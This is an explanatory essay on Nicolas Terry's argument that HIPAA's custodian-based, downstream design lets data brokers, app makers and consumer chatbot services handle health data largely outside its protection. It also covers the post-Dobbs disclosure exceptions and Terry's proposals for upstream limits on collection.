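# Nicolas Terry on regulatory disruption and arbitrage in health-data protection

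## What HIPAA protects and where its protection stops

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main US law on the confidentiality of medical records. Its rules bind doctors, hospitals, health insurers and the contractors who handle patient data for them, but seldom anyone else. A diagnosis that a hospital must keep confidential can therefore have very little legal protection once it is stored in a phone app or a marketing database.

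Nicolas Terry, a health-law scholar at Indiana University, argues that this split does more harm than an ordinary gap in the law. When some activities fall under a strict regime and similar ones fall under a lax regime, the result is lasting under-regulation and uncertainty, which Terry calls regulatory disruption. The split also invites regulatory arbitrage, in which a business deliberately does under the lax regime what the strict one forbids. Terry made this argument in "Regulatory Disruption and Arbitrage in Health-Care Data Protection", a 2017 article in the Yale Journal of Health Policy, Law & Ethics, and presented it at the Petrie-Flom Center's Health Law Workshop at Harvard.

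The article is one of several related works published from 2012 to 2023. A 2014 paper examined the health profiles that data brokers assemble. *Assessing the Thin Regulation of Consumer-Facing Health Technologies* (Terry, 2020) covered apps and wearables. *HIPAA v. Dobbs* (Bach and Terry, 2023) examined how far HIPAA could protect patients after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion.

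### How the rules work

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the HIPAA privacy rules because Congress missed its own three-year deadline to pass a privacy law. The 1996 Act pushed insurers and providers towards electronic billing, and privacy was partly a secondary priority in a broader reform of health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*. HHS proposed a rule in 1999, received more than 52,000 comments, published the final Privacy Rule in December 2000 and revised it in August 2002.

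The rules apply to three kinds of "covered entity": health plans, health-care providers, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data from one format to another. A provider becomes a covered entity by sending health information electronically in a standard transaction, such as an insurance claim or a referral request. Using email alone does not make a provider a covered entity. Firms that sell only car insurance or workers' compensation cover are not covered entities, although they also handle many medical files. A contractor that handles patient data for a covered entity, such as a billing company or a law firm, is a "business associate". At first the rules applied to business associates only through their contracts, but the HITECH Act of 2009 applied parts of the rules to them directly.

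The rules cover "protected health information", which is any information, on paper, on a screen or spoken aloud, that relates to a person's past, present or future health, care or payment for care, and that identifies the person or reasonably could. It includes names, addresses and birth dates. It does not include the employment records a hospital keeps on its own staff, because the hospital holds those as an employer.

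Courts are still deciding how far that definition reaches. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has revived a proposed class action by Facebook users who accuse Eyemart Express of disclosing their protected information to Meta. The court held that Eyemart and the trial court had read the definition too narrowly, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Revives Facebook Users' Eyemart Wiretap Suit*.

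A covered entity may not use or disclose protected information unless the rules permit it or the patient authorises it in writing. It must disclose in only two situations: when patients ask for their own records, and when HHS is investigating. It may disclose without asking the patient for treatment, payment and "health care operations", a broad category that includes quality reviews, underwriting, business planning and some fundraising. It may also disclose for listed public purposes, including certain reports to public authorities, court proceedings and police inquiries.

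The Congressional Research Service's *HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Standards* explains that any use or disclosure the rule does not otherwise permit or require needs the patient's written authorisation. This includes selling patient records and most uses of a psychotherapist's private session notes. Routine sharing does not need consent. HHS dropped an initial consent requirement in 2002, and providers can now choose whether to ask for it.

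Two other rules supplement the Privacy Rule. The Security Rule requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards for electronic records. The Breach Notification Rule requires covered entities to tell the people affected, HHS and sometimes the media when someone has obtained or used records improperly.

Data can also lawfully leave HIPAA's protection through de-identification, because the Privacy Rule places no restriction on de-identified information. Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* summarises the two methods a covered entity can use. Under "expert determination", a qualified expert applies statistical or scientific principles and concludes that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Under "safe harbor", the covered entity removes 18 listed identifiers and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information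 could identify the patient, alone or in combination with other information.

Both methods leave some risk of identification even when a covered entity applies them properly, as HHS acknowledged in guidance reported by JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*. Because HHS counts de-identifying records among "health care operations", a hospital needs no patient's permission to do it. The hospital can then pass the de-identified data to anyone, including a data broker, and the Privacy Rule no longer applies to it.

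### Duties that attach to the holder

Terry's first complaint is that HIPAA is sectoral. US data law generally has separate statutes for different industries, such as finance and health care, so a company's duties depend on its industry. Bach and Terry, citing the 2017 article, say HIPAA's "original sin" is that Congress built the law around a list of health-care custodians instead of covering anyone who collects or discloses health data.

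Their example is a gynaecological record that a patient downloads from a clinic to a phone. The Privacy Rule still covers the clinic's copy, but not the identical copy on the phone. Federal policy has encouraged such transfers because patients should be able to get their own records. Kirk Nahra, a privacy lawyer in Washington, writes in *Thinking About Healthcare Privacy in 2026* (Nahra, 2026) that under current law, when patients obtain their data, it "leaves" HIPAA's protection and enters a largely unregulated space.

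The law of medical devices shows that Congress can choose a different trigger. A device is a device whether the maker sells it to a hospital or to a shopper, and Terry argues that product regulation is less open to arbitrage for that reason. (It can still shrink. In 2016 Congress took software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" out of the definition of a device.)

A law based on the type of data, though, would have to define health data, which is difficult. Nahra thinks the category is close to losing its boundaries. A postcode says something about a person's health, and so do housing and the distance to good food. At some point, Nahra writes, health information is just all the data that exist about someone. HIPAA's custodian test avoids this problem by covering nearly everything a clinic holds about a patient, even an email address, because the clinic holds it. The "original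 sin" of relying on custodians therefore had an advantage, and anyone who wants to replace the test has to supply a workable definition of health data.

### Protection that starts after collection

Terry also criticizes HIPAA as a *downstream* law, meaning that its duties begin only once a covered entity has the data. An *upstream* law would limit whether, why and how much data anyone may collect, which HIPAA hardly does. Bach and Terry suggest that the "doctor/hospital/insurer" confidentiality rule would be an accurate name for the Privacy Rule, because confidentiality restricts disclosure, while privacy, in their strict sense, restricts collection.

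The Privacy Rule's history helps explain why it restricts disclosure rather than collection. In *Chasing Technology for 25 Years*, an essay in The Regulatory Review for HIPAA's anniversary, Terry traces the rule to the common-law duty of medical confidentiality. That duty arose because doctors and public-health officials needed information from people, who speak more freely when the listener must keep it confidential. A rule with that purpose has no reason to discourage collection. It also presupposes a relationship, such as doctor and patient, in which the person giving the information knows who is receiving it. A downstream rule, which applies after information has been collected, is therefore reasonable in a consulting room but much less so for a company that gathers data about people who have never heard of it.

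Confidentiality is only one of the tools available. The table below lists the tools that Bach and Terry take from the 2017 article, plus security rules and *point-of-use* rules, which forbid particular uses of data regardless of how the user obtained the data.

| Kind of rule | What it does | US example |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymisation | Makes the collector leave out identifying details from the start | State laws that allow anonymous HIV testing |
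| Limit on collection | Stops someone from gathering the data, or restricts how much | The ban on employers requesting genetic information |
| Inalienability | Forbids the transfer of certain data | HIPAA's bar on selling patient records without authorisation |
| Confidentiality | Restricts whom the holder may tell | The HIPAA Privacy Rule |
| Security | Makes the holder guard the data against theft and misuse | The HIPAA Security Rule |
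| Breach notification | Makes the holder tell people after a failure | The HIPAA Breach Notification Rule |
| Point of use | Forbids a given use, such as discrimination | The ban on genetic discrimination in employment |

The first two are upstream. Confidentiality, security and breach notification are downstream, and they make up nearly all of HIPAA.

### Reach and strictness

Terry's 2020 article plots the two complaints on one diagram. The horizontal axis shows a law's reach, or how many businesses, products and activities it covers. The vertical axis shows how strict its requirements are for those it covers. Sectoral design makes the law's reach too narrow, and the lack of upstream limits makes its requirements too lenient.

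HIPAA has a narrow reach and is only moderately strict, since even the hospitals it binds face few limits on what they collect. The power of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, over "unfair or deceptive" practices extends across most of the economy and sometimes overlaps with HIPAA, but Terry describes it as thin. In 2020 the FTC mostly checked whether companies kept the promises in their own privacy policies, and it occasionally brought a case against a repeat offender.

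The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does well on both scope and upstream protection. It uses broad terms such as "personal data" and "processing", so it applies to a game studio much as it does to a clinic. Its upstream duties include "purpose limitation", which ties data to a stated purpose, and "data minimisation", which limits collection to what that purpose needs.

The fourth law on the diagram, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, is American. It covers only genetic information and applies mainly to employers and health insurers, but it is strict within that scope. Employers may not request, require or buy genetic information about workers or their relatives, or discriminate based on it. Terry calls the act's limits on collection "somewhat exceptional" for the United States. They at least show that Congress can regulate the collection of data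 when it wants to.

The diagram is schematic. Terry assigns no scores, and the vertical axis combines how many duties a law imposes with how heavy they are. It still shows why neither wider reach nor stricter rules would be enough alone. If Congress extended HIPAA to every app maker and changed nothing else, app makers would have to keep their users' data confidential and secure, but they could still collect as much as they liked. Terry also finds that lax rules leave people exposed to surveillance and discrimination, while patchy reach confuses them about which rules apply and encourages businesses to seek out the weakest ones.

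### The exceptions inside health care

Bach and Terry argue that a record is not necessarily safe even while the hospital has it. Days after the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the Biden administration issued guidance to reassure patients that HIPAA would keep their reproductive records private. Bach and Terry reply that the Privacy Rule has always permitted a long list of disclosures, and that several of them depend on state law.

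HIPAA's broadest exception covers any disclosure "required by law", including state law. If a legislature ordered hospitals to report miscarriages, HIPAA would let them comply. Another exception covers court orders, warrants and subpoenas. A third allows reports of child abuse, and more than twenty states already treat drug exposure before birth as abuse or neglect. A fourth lets providers answer police requests about crime victims who are unable to consent. By 2018, 38 states had fetal homicide laws, under which a fetus could count as such a victim. Finally, a provider may disclose information to prevent a serious threat to health or safety. Bach and Terry think a court in a state that bans abortion could easily apply this exception to a patient who says she plans to have one.

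HHS reads the same provisions much more narrowly. Its guidance describes a hospital worker who suspects that a miscarrying patient took abortion pills, in a state that bans abortion after six weeks but does not require hospitals to report anyone. Telling the police would violate the Privacy Rule, and the hospital would have to notify both the patient and HHS of a breach. Nor may a clinic give records to police who ask for them without a court order or similar mandate. HHS also does not consider a plan to get a legal abortion in another state a "serious and imminent threat".

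Bach and Terry agree with HHS that health records can be disclosed in response to an enforceable legal demand, such as a reporting mandate or court order. HHS emphasizes that most states do not currently require such reports, while Bach and Terry point out that a state could start requiring them. They disagree with HHS about the serious-threat exception. The rule's text favors HHS's reading because it requires the threat to be imminent, but HHS acknowledges that its guidance does not have the force of law, so a judge could read the exception differently.

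Hospitals' actual practice may matter more than either reading. Between 2014 and 2016, Tennessee prosecuted at least 120 women for "fetal assault", in cases that all involved alleged drug use. Bach's study of those prosecutions found a great deal of medical information in the court files, but no subpoenas, court orders or other written legal process. One prosecutor told the researchers, "I never had any obstacles with the local hospitals at all." Bach and Terry acknowledge that hospitals may have reported lawfully to child-welfare agencies, which then told the police. The evidence comes from one state and one short-lived law, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that hospitals routinely insist on a warrant. The HHS office that enforces HIPAA is small and relies mainly on complaints and self-reporting, so it could easily miss quiet cooperation of this kind.

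In April 2024, HHS tried to close part of the gap with a rule that barred covered entities and business associates from disclosing records for use in investigating or punishing anyone for reproductive care that was lawful where it took place. Police, courts and others who wanted records potentially related to such care had to sign a statement that they were not seeking them for a forbidden purpose. A provider who received a request about care given elsewhere had to presume that the care was lawful, unless it knew otherwise or the requester produced substantial evidence that it was not. HHS gave the example of a woman who travels to another state for an abortion that is legal there, but the rule offered much less to a woman who ended a pregnancy illegally in her home state.

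A Texas doctor and her practice sued, and on 18 June 2025 a federal district court in Texas struck down most of the 2024 reproductive health privacy rule nationwide, so the older exceptions again apply to police requests. The plaintiffs argued that HHS had unlawfully limited mandatory child-abuse reporting, redefined terms in the statute and exceeded its authority, according to Reed Smith's *Federal court vacates 2024 HIPAA reproductive health privacy rule* (2025). Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk held that HHS "lacked clear delegated authority to fashion special protections" for this kind of medical information, as quoted in Stevens & Lee's *HIPAA Final Rule on Reproductive Health Care Privacy Struck Down*. Some changes to the privacy notices that patients receive survived, with a compliance date of 16 February 2026. In August 2026 HHS still said only on its website that it would "determine next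 steps".

Bach and Terry had anticipated the difficulty. They wanted HHS to narrow the exceptions that defer to state law and the police, but they questioned whether its powers extended that far. The 1996 statute contains a broad exception for public-health reporting, including reports of child abuse, and the Supreme Court had grown hostile to agencies that stretch old statutes to cover new problems.

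Congress has more freedom, and it has already protected one kind of record in roughly this way. Under a separate federal law, no one may use a patient's addiction-treatment record against that patient in a criminal case unless the patient consents or a judge issues a special order after weighing the public interest against the harm to the patient and to treatment. In 2020 Congress aligned much of that law with HIPAA, partly because doctors found it hard to keep two sets of records, but it kept the courtroom protections. Bach and Terry think similar treatment for reproductive records would come close to putting them out of prosecutors' reach.

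### HIPAA after 25 years

In his anniversary essay, Terry criticizes HIPAA's Privacy Rule as wordy and lacking general principles. He also argues that it has given providers who would rather not share records an excuse to withhold them, sometimes even from patients. The worst problem, in his view, is that the rule's effective reach keeps shrinking. HHS designed it for paper files and fax machines, but each year a larger share of health data comes from phones, watches and household devices whose makers are not covered entities.

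Yet Terry also calls HIPAA a "positive outlier", because consumer data in most other parts of the US economy have no comparable protection. But he thinks it is too closely fitted to the peculiar structure of American health care to serve as a model for anything else. The Regulatory Review essay concludes that patients, who receive a great many HIPAA privacy notices, may not realise how much of what they consider private health data circulates where HIPAA does not apply.

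## How data brokers and technology firms work outside HIPAA

Data brokers buy information about people from many sources, combine it and sell the results, often to marketers. A hospital may not sell a list of its diabetic patients without each patient's written authorisation. But a broker can work out from other evidence who probably has diabetes and sell a very similar list. HIPAA does not apply to that sale, because the broker is not a covered entity.

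In the book chapter *Big Data and Regulatory Arbitrage in Health Care* (Terry, 2016), Terry accepts that data analysis could greatly improve health care, but objects to the use of health data outside health care, where companies sort people into market segments and build profiles of them. Terry describes this as regulatory arbitrage, in which brokers have "learned to do in lightly-protected space what they are prohibited from doing" under HIPAA.

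Regulatory disruption is the wider condition that makes this possible. It consists of under-regulation and what the chapter calls "costly indeterminacy", meaning that patients, doctors and policymakers cannot tell when or how the law protects a piece of health data. For example, a doctor who wants to recommend a blood-pressure app would have to find out who made it, and for whom, before telling the patient whether the readings will stay confidential.

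Weak rules leave a business free to trade in health profiles, and confusion about HIPAA makes complaints less likely, since people who think it covers all their health information have no reason to ask what a broker knows. Regulatory arbitrage is always deliberate, but disruption can happen without anyone planning it, when companies invent products that Congress did not foresee in 1996.

### Apps and wearables

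Terry treats mobile health mostly as a case of disruption. *Will the Internet of Things Transform Healthcare?* (Terry, 2016) also uses the word in the commercial sense of the business scholar Clayton Christensen, for whom a disruptive product may start out worse than the established one but wins because it is cheaper, simpler and more convenient. Terry argues that electronic health records never disrupted medicine in this way, partly because insurers and other third parties pay for most care and partly because health data were too fragmented to move easily. Apps largely avoid these obstacles. People get them directly and use them at home, often before they are ill, and Terry calls such users "pre-patients". By 2015 the Apple and Android stores offered more than 165,000 health apps.

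The features that make apps convenient also tend to take them outside HIPAA. US data protection assumes that an institution collects the data, but app users hold their own data by default, on their phones. If a hospital commissions an app to monitor its patients or connect to its records, HIPAA will typically cover the developer's work. HIPAA does not cover most developers, who have no such contract, even if their apps do the same job. HHS, the FTC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the rules complicated enough to build an interactive tool that helps developers work out which laws apply. Members of Congress wrote to HHS about the problem in March 2016. Terry thought it ironic that they blamed a fairly powerless department when Congress itself had not passed a general privacy law.

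Data also move both out of and into HIPAA's protection. The copy of a record that a patient downloads loses that protection, as with the gynaecological record in Bach and Terry's example. Terry told a House subcommittee in July 2016 that the same is true of data that hospitals share with patients through application programming interfaces, which let one program request data from another, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Disrupter Series* (2017). Readings from apps and wearables gain HIPAA's protection once they reach a patient's electronic medical record, as the review *Smartphones in mental health* points out, although the app maker's own copy remains unprotected by HIPAA.

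An app maker in this position may not have set out to avoid regulation. Terry told the subcommittee that regulators were over-regulating some parts of this market and under-regulating others. The FDA's device rules arguably deterred responsible firms from making apps that diagnose or recommend treatment, while the agency had too few resources to pursue the many small sellers who seemed to ignore the rules. But Terry saw "acute under-regulation" in data protection. An app maker that uses this freedom to sell its users' readings to advertisers is much closer to a data broker.

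Outsiders have trouble finding out how many app makers do that. One method is to read their privacy policies, as Sarah Blenner and colleagues did for Android diabetes apps in a 2016 study in the Journal of the American Medical Association. Summarising the results at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, Representative Jan Schakowsky said that 80% of the apps had no privacy policy and that half of those with a policy shared user data with third parties. So only about one app in ten had a policy and did not share data. Neither a missing policy nor a reassuring one proves whether an app sold data.

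Researchers have also tested the devices themselves. Andrew Hilts, Christopher Parsons and Jeffrey Knockel compared fitness trackers in 2016, and Terry cites their finding that many gave off a persistent, unique Bluetooth identifier, which could let someone else track the wearer. Terry also told the subcommittee about an English study that found major security flaws even in apps that the National Health Service had approved. All of these results describe the market of about a decade ago.

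Another witness, Bettina Experton, whose company Humetrix makes health-record apps, was more optimistic about security. She argued that data are safer encrypted on patients' own phones, because a thief would have to break into millions of phones instead of one central server. That is a reasonable answer to theft, but it does not help if the app maker copies and sells the data.

According to Terry, Apple's app store required developers to publish a privacy policy and barred health apps from using the data they collected for advertising or data mining. Terry considered these the only rigorous app-store rules at the time, but told the subcommittee that the companies willing to comply were not the ones to worry about.

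### Three sources of health-data proxies

A health-data proxy is a profile built outside HIPAA that reveals much the same information as a medical record. In his 2014 article *Big Data Proxies and Health Privacy Exceptionalism*, Terry identifies three kinds of data that brokers can build proxies from.

Terry calls one kind of health data held outside HIPAA "laundered" HIPAA data, which starts out as ordinary patient records. After someone gets medical care, pharmacies, insurers, laboratories and record-system companies automatically send details to data-mining companies, according to The Century Foundation's *Strengthening Protection of Patient Medical Data*. HIPAA allows this only if the sender first de-identifies the records. The data-mining companies then pool and analyse the records and sell the results or access to the data.

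*Commercializing Personal Health Information* examines similar databases in Canada, where brokers hold millions of de-identified records from family doctors and other primary-care providers. According to the documents the study reviewed, these databases are especially valuable to drug companies, which could use them to show regulators that a drug is safe and effective, support marketing and learn how doctors prescribe.

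The American trade in patient data is large. IMS Health, a data company now part of IQVIA, stated in its share filing that it held about 400 million anonymous patient records and more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data. Enriquez-Sarano (2021) argues in *Data Rich and Knowledge Poor* that Congress helped create this market. The HITECH Act got doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records, and its interaction with HIPAA led to a commercial market in the data, while academic scientists could not get enough for large-scale research.

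Calling this arbitrage takes some care, because HIPAA does not forbid a company from buying de-identified data, and the buyer can't simply look up a named patient. The term fits better if the buyer links the records back to individuals, or uses them to learn which habits and purchases go with which illnesses and then applies those patterns to people it can name. Even without names, companies may be able to target patients who have similar characteristics, according to the Canadian study.

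Terry's next category is patient-curated data, health information that people gather or keep for themselves. It includes the records they download and the readings, symptoms and meals they log in an app. Companies can identify these people much more easily, because users often sign in with a name or an email address. An app maker can combine the readings with whatever else it knows about the user and pass the whole profile to a broker or advertiser. Sometimes it can infer a condition without any readings. Schakowsky observed at the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing that merely downloading a blood-sugar app suggests that the user has diabetes.

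The remaining category is what Terry calls "medically inflected" data. These data have never been part of a medical record, but they say something about a person's health. Card purchases and internet searches are the obvious examples, and the Wall Street Journal quoted Terry on them in a 2013 article called "Data Mining to Recruit Sick People". Terry told the newspaper that "Big Data essentially can operate in a HIPAA-free zone", according to Indiana University McKinney School of Law's *Professor Terry Talks about "Medically Infected Data" in WSJ Article* (2013). ("Infected" is a misprint for "inflected".)

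The list of possible inputs has grown since then. *Health Policy and Privacy Challenges Associated With Digital Technology*, a 2020 study based on expert interviews, mentions smart mattresses that monitor sleep, location data that can identify visitors to abortion clinics, and Facebook's analysis of users' language for signs of mental illness. Brokers combine data like these and use statistical models to produce results such as health risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to become ill or need expensive care. The study concludes that no clear line separates health data from other data.

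HIPAA does not stop anyone from inferring an illness from a person's shopping, and a broker might object that this is not the same as disclosing a medical record. Terry's argument, however, depends on what the buyer gets. If the inference is accurate enough to replace the record, the buyer has little reason to care that no doctor disclosed anything. People may also suffer for illnesses they don't have when the inference is wrong.

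Terry expects proxies to undermine health privacy exceptionalism, the position that health data deserve stronger protection than most other personal data. Strict rules can still cover medical records while buyers get equivalent information elsewhere. In practice, health information would then have only the very low level of protection that applies to most other data in the United States.

### One glucose reading

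Suppose a woman with diabetes has a blood-glucose test at her clinic. HIPAA applies to the result in the clinic's record because the clinic bills insurers electronically, which makes it a covered entity, and because the result identifies her.

A patient downloads a test result from her clinic to a diabetes app she found in an app store. HIPAA still applies to the clinic's copy but not to the app maker's, because the app maker is neither a covered entity nor a contractor working for one. If the clinic had hired the app maker to provide the app for its patients, HIPAA would cover both copies, though the app might look exactly the same to her. If she later sends the clinic a month of readings from home, HIPAA will apply to the copy in her clinic record but not to the app maker's copy.

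A clinic patient buys glucose tablets and sugar-free jam at a supermarket, using a loyalty card, and searches online for low-carbohydrate recipes. A broker obtains both sets of data and concludes that she is probably diabetic, though she might have been shopping for her father. HIPAA does not apply to the purchases, the searches or the conclusion, because none of the companies involved is handling the data as a covered entity or for one. It would apply to a prescription from the supermarket's pharmacy. HIPAA gives her a right to see her clinic record but not the broker's inference.

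HIPAA could still cover the broker's conclusion if the clinic bought it and used it in her care. *Privacy protections to encourage use of health-relevant digital data in a learning health system* explains that HIPAA can cover information that doesn't look medical if a covered entity holds it and uses it for a purpose related to health or health care. HIPAA can therefore protect a shopping list that a clinic uses this way, even though it doesn't protect a glucose reading in an app.

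### What buyers can do with a profile

Advertising is the most familiar use, and some people may not mind it much. Terry is more concerned about uses that deprive people of money or opportunities, and told the subcommittee that health data seem particularly open to discriminatory use. A health score makes discrimination easier because it reduces scattered information to one number that a company can use without any medical knowledge.

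Life insurers are among the users Terry names. They have an interest in how long their customers will live, and they are not covered entities under HIPAA. The federal ban on genetic discrimination does little to restrain them because it applies mainly to employers and health insurers. An insurer normally needs an applicant's permission to get medical records from a doctor, but it could learn much the same thing from proxy data without involving the doctor.

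Insurers can also ask customers for the data directly. Some have offered lower premiums to people who wear fitness trackers, an offer that is formally voluntary but feels less so to someone who can't afford the full price. Employers have also promoted the devices through wellness programmes. Terry expected the pressure to increase, and thought the question might soon become where companies can force people to wear trackers and what limits apply to the data.

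Later critics have added other harms. In *Beyond HIPAA*, a report from the privacy advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, Geoghegan, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) describe companies that set prices according to what they know about each customer. In their hypothetical, a company charges two people more for a medical device because of their recent searches. The richer person pays, but the poorer one may go without the device. They also argue that people who expect to be tracked may put off seeing a doctor until their condition is worse.

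It is hard to establish how often a profile changes what a person pays or whether an insurer accepts them. People who get a high quote rarely learn what data went into it, so they cannot complain about the data.

### Chatbots and medical records

Geoghegan and colleagues write that many people now ask consumer AI systems for medical advice, and that health apps and chatbots typically do not meet the FDA's standards for medical devices. Someone confused by a test result can give a chatbot the result, or a whole medical record if the service accepts one.

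Whether HIPAA applies to a chatbot company depends on whom the company is working for. If a hospital hires it to summarise patients' records, the company is a business associate, and HIPAA binds it for that work. If a patient uploads the same record to the company's consumer service, HIPAA generally does not apply, even if the company uses the same model.

The difference also affects how companies can develop AI. In *The US AI health data collision*, a briefing for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2026) reports that federal law puts some limits on how hospitals, health insurers and a few other kinds of organisation can use personal data to train and test AI models. Many other companies have far more freedom to use the same data.

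Much of users' protection on a consumer service depends on the company's own terms. The important points are whether the company can train models on users' uploads, whether it can share them with advertisers or other companies, and how long it keeps them after a user deletes them. A clear promise has some legal force because the FTC can treat breaking it as deception, but the company decides what to promise. At the 2016 House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, Representative Yvette Clarke asked Terry whether anything would stop an app outside HIPAA from selling personal information if its privacy policy allowed the sale. Terry said it was very difficult to find a clear "yes". Some states have since passed laws that change the answer for their residents.

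Terry developed the ideas of disruption and arbitrage before these chatbots existed, so applying them here goes beyond what Terry wrote. Disruption seems clearly present, because a hospital's system and a consumer chatbot can explain the same test result to the same patient under very different rules, and few patients are likely to know that. The disruption remains even if the chatbot company behaves well, because the patient's protection still depends largely on terms the company wrote.

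A company that uses an uploaded record only to answer the patient's question is not engaged in arbitrage, because it is not doing anything that HIPAA was meant to prevent. Terry's description of the brokers would fit quite well if the company offered a free consumer service to collect records that hospitals could not lawfully sell to it, and then used them for advertising or sold them.

A company that sells health data is harder to fault when its users have agreed to terms that allow the sale. Their agreement matters, since HIPAA also lets patients authorise the sale of their records. But HIPAA requires a written authorisation for the sale, and a patient who accepts long general terms to ask about a blood test may not realise that they allow the company to sell the data.

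## Terry's remedy and the objections to it

Terry has argued for limits on the collection of health data since at least 2012, but how much new law he wants has varied. In *Protecting Patient Privacy in the Age of Big Data*, Terry (2012) proposed an incremental approach rather than an exhaustive overhaul of HIPAA. He borrowed from privacy proposals that the White House and the FTC had recently published, and he wanted the federal government to "put real limits on the collection and processing of personal information". He also thought that responsible researchers should be able to ask patients for their data, and that patients needed a coherent system for deciding whether to share it, which existing rules did not provide.

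This was incremental only in relation to HIPAA. Real limits on collecting all kinds of personal information would probably have needed a new, much broader federal statute.

Terry called more explicitly for upstream protection "of broad applicability", without HIPAA's narrow definitions of who counts as a data custodian, in the conclusion of his 2014 article on health-data proxies. That conclusion had appeared earlier in the law-blog post *Safe Hands?* (2013). He also warned that privacy advocates might lose, because much of the federal government was becoming fond of big data and officials might find it awkward to restrict companies' use of it.

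In *Navigating the Incoherence of Big Data Reform Proposals* (2015), Terry compared five major federal reports on privacy from 2012 to 2014. All five favoured more regulation of data brokers but recommended quite different laws. The White House published a draft bill in 2015, which Terry criticised for relying too much on industry codes of conduct and for overriding state laws that gave people more protection.

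In July 2016 Terry asked Congress for federal law that would protect health information "wherever it happens to reside", according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce transcript. Under questioning he also recommended a comprehensive privacy law for all industries, which he called his "optimistic suggestion". Only the first proposal would require a legal definition of health information.

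He also offered the subcommittee a smaller proposal based on the "Pottery Barn rule", the popular saying that a customer who breaks something in the shop has to pay for it. HHS was getting hospitals to release records to patients' apps, and Terry argued that an agency with the power to make data leave hospitals should also have the power to protect the data afterward. This would still be useful, because HIPAA largely stops protecting medical records once patients upload them to consumer AI services, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* points out. But the rule would not protect data that never came from a hospital.

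In his 2017 article, Terry settled on a hybrid that would keep HIPAA's downstream rules inside health care and apply new limits on data collection and use outside it.

### Testing the hybrid on a diabetes inference

Terry gave the subcommittee the example of a shopper who uses a supermarket loyalty card when buying a diabetes testing kit. The data goes up into what he called "the data broker cloud". Suppose a broker infers from this and other purchases that the shopper is diabetic, and sells the inference to a life insurer. State insurance law may already affect such a sale, as may the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives the FTC authority over some brokers. Setting those laws aside makes it easier to see what each part of the hybrid adds.

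HIPAA would still bind the shopper's clinic but not the broker. Keeping it matters because without it the insurer could buy the diagnosis directly from the clinic.

An upstream rule would apply much earlier, at the checkout. Under a purpose limitation like the one in European law, a supermarket that recorded purchases to run its loyalty scheme could not give the records to a broker for health profiling. Data minimisation might also require the supermarket to delete the list of items once it had awarded the points. If the rule worked, the broker would never get the records and could not sell health inferences drawn from them to anyone.

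The rule's effect depends heavily on how Congress words it. A supermarket could announce a purpose as broad as "marketing and analytics". *The Great Regulatory Dodge* (Nissenbaum, Strandburg and Viljoen, 2023) finds this weakness in California's general privacy law, which ties a company to the purposes it discloses but does little to restrict those purposes. The rule would also have to cover inferences, since the broker never collects the diagnosis.

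A point-of-use rule would forbid the insurer to charge more or refuse cover because of the inference. It would work even if the limits on collection had not stopped the data from being gathered, and it would protect someone who bought the testing kit for a relative. Pasquale and Ragone (2014), in *Protecting Health Privacy in an Era of Big Data Processing*, had a similar concern about "medical reputations" that companies could use to deny people opportunities.

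Terry discussed this approach in the 2014 article as a way to remove buyers' reasons for wanting the data. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, for example, broadly requires health insurers to accept applicants and stops them from excluding pre-existing conditions, so they have much less reason to pay for a prediction of diabetes. Terry thought this made some arguments for special privacy protection for genetic data less urgent, and he described reducing discrimination as a realistic long-term goal.

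Life insurance is a harder case because insurers set prices according to how long people are likely to live. A complete ban on considering diabetes would let people who know they have it buy cover at the ordinary price, and other customers would bear the extra cost. A narrower rule could let insurers rely on applicants' own answers and on records that applicants agree to release, but not on data brokers' inferences. Applicants would then know what the insurer had seen and could correct any errors. Regulators might still struggle to detect a broker's inference if it was one of hundreds of inputs to a risk score.

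The broker could also sell the same inference to an advertiser or an employer. A rule about life insurers would not prevent that, but limits on collection would, which is probably the best reason for having both kinds of rule.

### What Terry would regulate first

By 2020 Terry was describing a law with both wide reach and strict duties as the "obvious but politically unlikely" model. Health Data Management's *Why better coordination could enhance data protection*, a commentary on another of his articles, expressed similar doubt that Congress would act soon. It suggested that states might add their own upstream limits, and that the resulting patchwork might lead to a uniform federal standard.

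A federal law could also weaken privacy protections. After California passed its general privacy law in 2018, more companies supported federal legislation, but Terry found that they wanted weaker protections and a clause that would override California's law and any laws modelled on it.

Terry's fallback was to rank the problems by whether people deal with the company that holds their data. Regulators should start with companies that people have no dealings with, and data brokers are the clearest case. Someone who dislikes an app's terms can at least delete the app or choose another one. Outside Vermont, which had made brokers register, a person in 2020 probably did not know which brokers held their data or how to contact them. Market pressure and negotiation over consent cannot work under those conditions.

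Terry does not think the market protects privacy well enough, even where people deal directly with the company. Few health apps competed on privacy. Apple was betting that customers would pay for it, and Euki, an app from the non-profit Women Help Women, kept everything on the user's phone, but the leading fertility apps sold de-identified, aggregated data to buyers that included employers and health insurers. Terry calls the usual system of notice and consent "bankrupt". He wants to replace it with a right to make companies delete personal data, and he thinks lawmakers should consider some data minimisation tied to the purpose of collection.

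The ranking makes sense, but it does not fully fit the diabetes example. The shopper has never heard of the broker but deals with the supermarket every week. If Congress regulated only brokers, the supermarket could make the inference itself and sell it directly to the insurer.

Terry hopes that intermediaries will help protect health data. Companies that run phone platforms can build technical barriers, as Apple and Google did against automated calls, and app stores can ban apps that misuse health data. Google also stopped accepting advertisements for unproven medical techniques, such as some stem-cell treatments. Research ethics boards can protect people who contribute data through an app, and doctors can steer patients towards trustworthy products.

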